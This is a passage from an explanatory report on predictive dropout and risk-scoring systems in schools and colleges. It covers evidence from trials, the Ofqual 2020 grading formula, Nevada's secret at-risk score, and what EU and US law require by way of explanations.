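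An interpretable model that leaves out race can still use features that differ by race. In Virginia, nine of the ten most important features for predicting course completion differed significantly between Black and White students. A five-item scoring system that used grades would show a counsellor exactly how a low grade raised a student's predicted risk, but not why Black students had lower grades on average.

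The school-and-district model for Wisconsin also has this problem. It doesn't use each student's own race, but it includes the racial make-up of the district.

Part of the bias in Virginia came from missing information. A larger share of Black students than White students were in their first term and had no college record yet, and the bias was more than twice as large for new students as for returning ones. High-school transcripts or a survey of new students might reduce the bias. Switching to a black box probably wouldn't, since random forests had similar gaps in accuracy between Black and White students. Kung and Yu likewise concluded that interpretable models did not make predictions less fair.

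### Trials of flags and outreach

The Wisconsin study compared students after the fact. Randomised trials give stronger evidence, and several have tested what happens when staff get predictions or contact flagged students.

In the most relevant study, *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education*, Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues (2021) gave counsellors at a large Dutch university information about the risk of individual first-year students. The system identified at-risk students accurately, but using it in counselling neither reduced dropout nor improved academic performance. The researchers suggest that counsellors may also need feedback they can act on and recommended ways to counsel students.

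Better explanations might provide some of that feedback, but they can't show which kind of counselling works.

Trials in American high schools produced similar results. Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, in which roughly half the schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, slightly fewer of their students were chronically absent, but the system had no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grades. The schools found the system hard to put into practice. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

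Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam universities in Britain each emailed flagged students about available support, and advisers also called a randomly chosen group of them. Neither university found a measurable difference between the groups in how much students engaged with their studies afterwards, according to *New report using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions* from TASO, a British centre that evaluates ways to help students succeed. The Nottingham Trent analysis covered over 2,100 students, according to Wonkhe's *Learning analytics are a part of the what works toolkit*, so the calls are unlikely to have had a large effect. Because both groups got the email, the trials can't show whether flagging students is better than doing nothing.

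Later trials at three British universities tested automatic messages that pointed students with low engagement towards well-being services. Times Higher Education's *Student well-being 'nudges' have 'no measurable impact'* reports that students didn't engage with the messages or use the services more. TASO (2026) describes how the University of Staffordshire, apparently one of the three, compared students who received a notification with students who had the same app but received none.

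A large randomised trial from 2020 had more encouraging results. Students with a 31% to 40% predicted chance of completing were significantly more likely to stay enrolled if they received motivational contact (cited in Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani, 2025, *Stabilising Learner Trajectories*).

In their own study, Susnjak and his co-authors looked at 1,859 students at Massey University in New Zealand. They matched these students, whom staff had contacted between 2022 and 2024 using a daily prediction as one of their main guides, with similar students on the same programmes who got no support. The supported students failed fewer courses and earned higher grades, but it is unclear whether they progressed faster towards a qualification.

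A comparison like this can be misleading if the unsupported group includes students who have quietly stopped studying. The team guarded against that by matching students mainly on their predicted chance of success the previous month, which falls quickly when a student stops logging in. Matching can't rule out differences the university didn't record, such as motivation, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's.

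Two other trials show how hard it is to get such evidence. A randomised trial of support for at-risk first-year students at Curtin University in Australia found that the same support didn't work for everyone, according to ACSES, which runs a national registry of such trials. In a 2024 trial with commerce students, researchers had trouble getting the necessary data, and Ho (2026) describes the trial as unsuccessful.

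### Why the trials don't settle the choice of model

These studies compared flagging students with not flagging them, or one kind of outreach with another. None varied whether staff could interpret the model. They support the view that good predictions alone aren't enough to help students, but they don't show that interpretability makes no difference.

A few of the trials used flags that anyone could understand, so staff could know exactly why a student was on the list. According to TASO, Nottingham Trent's alert went off when a first-year student had used none of the university's monitored systems for 10 days in a row, or 14 days for older students. Curtin flagged students who had used a course's learning system 15 times or fewer in the first three weeks, according to *Promising Practices for Management* (2024). At Nottingham Trent, a phone call after the alert still wasn't measurably better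 than an email. But the alert only told staff that the student had stopped using these systems, and a readable model with grades, attendance and unpaid fees might give an adviser more to work with.

Massey University's model is a black box, and Susnjak's team used SHAP to check that it relied on sensible features, such as recent failures and past grades. Students who got support did better, but there was no comparison group whose advisers used an interpretable model.

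A trial comparing how the two approaches affect graduation rates would need about 3,600 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 73%. Few colleges have that many flagged students, but Wisconsin gave red labels to about 7,150 students in each grade every year. The trial should probably assign whole schools to one model or the other, because counsellors in the same school would share information, but this would require even more students.

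## What public accountability and the law require

A student who disagrees with a counsellor can say so when they meet. If a formula sets her grades or her school's budget, she needs another way to challenge it, such as an appeal, a court case or public pressure. In two well-known cases, England's exam regulator published its formula, while Nevada used a vendor's secret model.

### England's exam grades in 2020

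England cancelled its school-leaving exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. The regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to submit a grade for every student in every subject and to rank each class from best to worst. It expected many of these grades to be too generous, so for most classes it calculated grades with the method described in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). For each school and subject, the formula first estimated what share of students should reach a given grade:

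share in 2020 = C + r(q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who reached that grade in the previous few years. q is the share expected from the 2020 class's earlier exam results, and p is the share expected from the previous classes' earlier results. r is the fraction of students whose earlier results are on record.

Suppose that in past years 20% of a school's maths students got an A or better, although their earlier results predicted 25%. If the 2020 class's earlier results predict 30%, and every student has earlier results on record, the formula gives 20 + (30 − 25) = 25%. Leaving aside some later national adjustments, the five students the teacher ranked highest in a class of 20 would get at least an A, whatever grades the teacher had proposed for them.

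A maths teacher could do this calculation on paper, and its flaws were easy to see. An outstanding student at a school with poor past results could miss the top grade whatever she had achieved. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which favoured private schools because they had more of these classes. About 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades. After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual dropped the formula, and each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

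This success for readability came late. Ofqual had consulted on its general approach in the spring, but it published the report with the details on the day students got their A-level results, as its *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) confirms. It released computer code for the calculation only in December, according to Education Business' *Code used to calculate qualification grades in summer 2020 published*. Schools therefore couldn't test the formula on their own students while there was still time to change it.

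Being able to read the formula didn't give students a good way to contest their grades either. Schools could appeal on limited grounds, such as a data error, but a student couldn't appeal by arguing that she would have done better in the exam. Public pressure succeeded because hundreds of thousands of families got their results on the same morning. A student whom a college places in remedial maths doesn't have that public pressure on her side, so she depends much more on a formal right of appeal.

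The formula's effect on poorer students is less clear than the protests suggested. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reported that the adjustments were similar across groups overall. They were larger for better-off students at the top two grades, and for poorer students at lower grades. But even with similar averages, the formula could be unfair to a strong student whose school had never had a top grade. Publishing the formula let people object to this directly, without first proving that it harmed one group more than another.

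### Nevada's at-risk score

Nevada gives schools extra money for pupils at risk of not graduating. State law defines them as the 20% of pupils who most need help to graduate, and leaves the choice of measures to the State Board of Education. The state used to count pupils from low-income families. It now uses a score from Infinite Campus, the company whose software holds the state's student records. The score runs from 50 to 150 and can change daily, according to Education Week (2024).

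Outsiders know quite a lot about the score, but not how the company calculates it. Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, write that a machine-learning algorithm uses about 70 pieces of data on academic performance, attendance, behaviour, home life and economic stability. Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* lists grade average, absences, changes of address and immigrant status among them. The cut-off is also public. It was 72 in the first year, and Infinite Campus told Education Week that it doesn't advise states on where to set it. But a school can't work out a pupil's score from her records, because the company hasn't disclosed how the model weighs them.

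The change cut the number of pupils who qualified by more than three quarters, but total funding rose, as these figures from the Nevada Department of Education show:

| | Earlier definition | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils funded as at-risk | 271,618 | 63,049 | 60,727 |
| Total funding | $66.9 million | $197.8 million | $200.1 million |
| Funding per pupil | $246 | $3,138 | $3,294 |
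| Pupils funded in Washoe County | 17,991 | 4,912 | 3,147 |
| Funding in Washoe County | $4.3 million | $15.4 million | $10.4 million |

(The counts for the last two years leave out pupils for whom schools already get more money, because they are learning English or have a disability.)

The new definition therefore concentrated more money on fewer pupils, which may well be sensible, but schools can't predict how much they will get or check why. Washoe County lost a third of its at-risk funding in a single year. Across the state, 47% of the pupils who qualified in 2022 no longer did in 2023, according to a Nevada Department of Education presentation. Some had left the state's schools or moved to another funding category, but more than half of those who stopped qualifying did so because their scores had risen.

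Educate Nevada Now, a group that campaigns on school funding, complains in *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* that pupils can lose the support that helped them improve. A readable model wouldn't solve this problem, which comes mostly from paying for a fixed fifth of pupils. If every pupil in Nevada became more likely to graduate, a fifth would still count as at-risk, and a school that improved faster than the others would still lose money.

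Differences between racial groups are also hard to judge. Tanner's team found that the score put 46% of Black pupils and 9% of White pupils in the at-risk group. Since this flag brings money, a high rate isn't necessarily a disadvantage. It would be unfair if the model misjudged how much help each group needed, but Tanner and colleagues assumed the score was accurate and didn't test it. The state could test it without examining how the model works, by comparing past scores with who later graduated.

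Keeping the formula secret has one advantage. If it were public, a school could work out which entries in its records would bring in another $3,294, and might become less eager to correct an absence that a teacher had recorded by mistake. Auditing attendance records would protect better against this, since schools can guess that absences count even without seeing the formula.

Nevada was still using the score in October 2025, when Tanner and colleagues published the analysis that the state's board of education had requested. Five years earlier, England had dropped its formula for exam grades after four days. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a lower exam grade hurts a student immediately and visibly, while a family may never notice that a school has lost money. But unlike Ofqual's critics, who could point to the rule they objected to, critics in Nevada could mostly object only that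 they hadn't seen the one used there.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to a student's data whether a school uses a neural network or a formula on paper. Article 22 generally bars organisations from making solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

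Article 15 gives people access to their data and, for such automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Much depends on how courts interpret "solely". Ofqual maintained in 2020 that its grades weren't automated decisions, because teachers and exam-board staff took part. The EU Court of Justice made that kind of argument harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor's risk score could be the decision if a college's staff almost always follow it when placing students.

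The Court explained what counts as a meaningful explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

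A college therefore couldn't satisfy the GDPR by sending a student the 200 weights of a logistic regression, but a short scoring system and a sentence on how her record scored would probably be enough. For a black box, the Court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation.

The ruling also prevents a company from refusing to provide information just because it considers the information a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule. A vendor may still be able to keep its model's exact weights from a student, but the authority or court would make that decision.

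A flag that only prompts a counsellor to call is unlikely to meet Article 22's conditions, because a phone call doesn't significantly affect a student in the legal sense. The student should still be able to see the score and the data behind it, since both are her personal data, and she can have errors corrected. But she probably has no right to an explanation of the model.

### Whether the AI Act covers a dropout flag

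The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, and Annex III of the Act lists four such uses in education:

- deciding who gets into an institution or programme, or assigning students to one
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access
- monitoring students for cheating during tests.

Predicting dropout isn't on the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples that show roughly where the line runs:

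| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Showing teachers how engaged students are and how they are progressing | No |
| Suggesting programmes to students from interests they enter themselves | No |
| Proposing grades that count towards a final result | Yes |
| Recommending to staff whether a student belongs in a beginner or advanced class | Yes |
| Recommending a special-education placement and how much support a student needs | Yes |
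| Deciding who is eligible for a scholarship | Yes |

If a college buys a system that predicts who will drop out, and counsellors use its flags only to decide whom to call, the system is probably not high-risk. It doesn't admit students, assign them to courses or look for cheating. It does use grades, but the Commission limits "evaluating learning outcomes" to assessments that count towards a final decision, such as a course grade. The Commission excludes software that tracks engagement and progress for teachers from that category, and a counselling flag is much more like that software than like a grading system.

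The flag creates a profile of each student, and under the Act a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. But this rule only stops those systems from using an exemption for minor tasks, such as sorting application files. It doesn't add new uses to the list.

The answer changes if the college also uses the flag to choose between regular and remedial maths. That use is on the list, and the exemption doesn't apply because the system profiles students. Having a counsellor approve every placement wouldn't change this, because the European Commission considers human involvement irrelevant to whether a use is on the list. The classification depends on the provider's stated purpose. If a vendor sells the system for counselling only and the college uses it for placement, the college can take on the provider's legal duties.

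Some cases are harder. A flag that automatically assigns a student to tutoring doesn't change her course, but it may come close to assessing how much support she needs. A counsellor might also use a dropout flag to talk a student out of an advanced class, though no one intended the system for that purpose. The student would then lose the same opportunity as she would under a formal placement system, but have fewer rights.

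The two public cases don't fit the list well either. Ofqual's grades clearly evaluated learning outcomes, but its formula was arguably a rule written entirely by people, which the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover. Nevada's score comes from machine learning, but the state uses it to allocate money to schools, not to decide where pupils study. A similar system in Europe might therefore fall outside the education list, although it would distribute about $200 million a year.

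The Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines aren't binding, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

### What the Act requires, and when

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known limitations and, where relevant, how well it works for particular groups. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the "interpretation tools and methods available". Article 26 requires a school to tell students when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

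Under Article 86, a student can demand an explanation if a school bases a decision on a system from the list and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The school must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right goes further than the GDPR in one respect, because it applies even if a person made the final decision. A student whose counsellor followed a model's recommendation and put her in remedial maths could use Article 86 where Article 22 might not help her.

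Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the requirements for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. One reason was that technical standards for complying with the Act weren't ready. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the service keeps up to date.

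The amendment didn't postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the provision that makes a listed system high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, and a student would have difficulty claiming the right under Article 86 before then.

The Act's high-risk rules don't apply to a placement system sold before December 2027 if its design never changes significantly, unless the system is for public authorities. In that case, the vendor and the authority have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Public universities and state schools would probably count as public authorities, but a private university could use the old system indefinitely. It is unclear whether refitting a model to new students every year, as Wisconsin did, would be a significant change.

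### Law in the United States

The federal student-privacy law, FERPA, lets parents and adult students inspect education records and ask the school to correct them. It doesn't entitle parents or students to an explanation of a prediction. Some states have gone further, but their laws often don't cover schools.

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI covers decisions about "education enrollment or an education opportunity". As passed, it would give people the main reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. It doesn't require companies to reveal trade secrets. Legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026, and the law is still disputed, so a college should check the current text before relying on it.

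In 2025 California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decisions that cover admissions, educational credentials, suspension and expulsion. From 1 January 2027, businesses must explain on request how the technology reached its output and how they used it. But the rules apply to for-profit businesses, not public schools, and only to technology that replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. A system would fall outside the rules if a counsellor really considered each case.

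Minnesota's privacy law comes closest to a right to a counterfactual explanation. When profiling leads to a significant decision, including one about education, the person can ask why and, if feasible, what she could have done to get a different result. But the law exempts government bodies and records that FERPA covers, so most students at public schools and colleges can't use it to question a risk score.

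US courts have also considered secret scores under constitutional law. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing even though the owner kept the method secret, as long as the judges received written warnings about the scores' limitations. In 2017, however, a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers' claim against their school district go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could lead to them losing their jobs. A vendor had used a secret method to calculate how much each teacher improved test results. The district then settled.

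The Houston judge reasoned that a public body might have to stop using a secret score for such decisions if it couldn't give people a fair way to challenge them, but didn't order the vendor to publish its method. Students might make a similar argument about an expulsion, but it would be harder to make about an offer of tutoring, which takes nothing away from them.

### Explanations or interpretable models

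None of these laws requires a school to use an interpretable model, as Rudin's stronger proposal sometimes would, or to report how accurate one would be, as her weaker proposal would. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state their system's accuracy, but not to compare it with that of a small tree or an additive model. A vendor could therefore comply without finding out whether an interpretable model would predict as well as its black box.

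The law generally requires an explanation but does not specify how to produce it. Article 14's reference to interpretation tools suggests that EU legislators expected some systems to need them, so the law does not rule out LIME and SHAP. Whether a post-hoc explanation is good enough depends on the legal right involved.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* sets a fairly demanding standard, requiring an explanation to describe the principles *actually* applied. A LIME explanation may not do this. SHAP values don't show what would have changed the outcome, and a counterfactual explanation can hide the main reason, as it did for the 34-year-old student in remedial maths. A college that uses a black-box model would be safest giving a student the full list of features with their contributions and offering to rerun the model on a corrected or altered record.

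Article 86 may be easier to satisfy, since it requires an explanation only of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't explicitly require the explanation to match how the model works, so a school might try to comply with a short list of features from LIME, even if the list was wrong.

The college could answer both kinds of request directly from an interpretable model, so nobody would have to argue about whether the explanation was faithful. The college would still have to put the answer in plain language. The law therefore gives schools a practical reason to prefer interpretable models for placement and admission, where students are most likely to demand explanations. It gives them much less reason for counselling, because a flag that leads only to a phone call mostly falls outside these rules.
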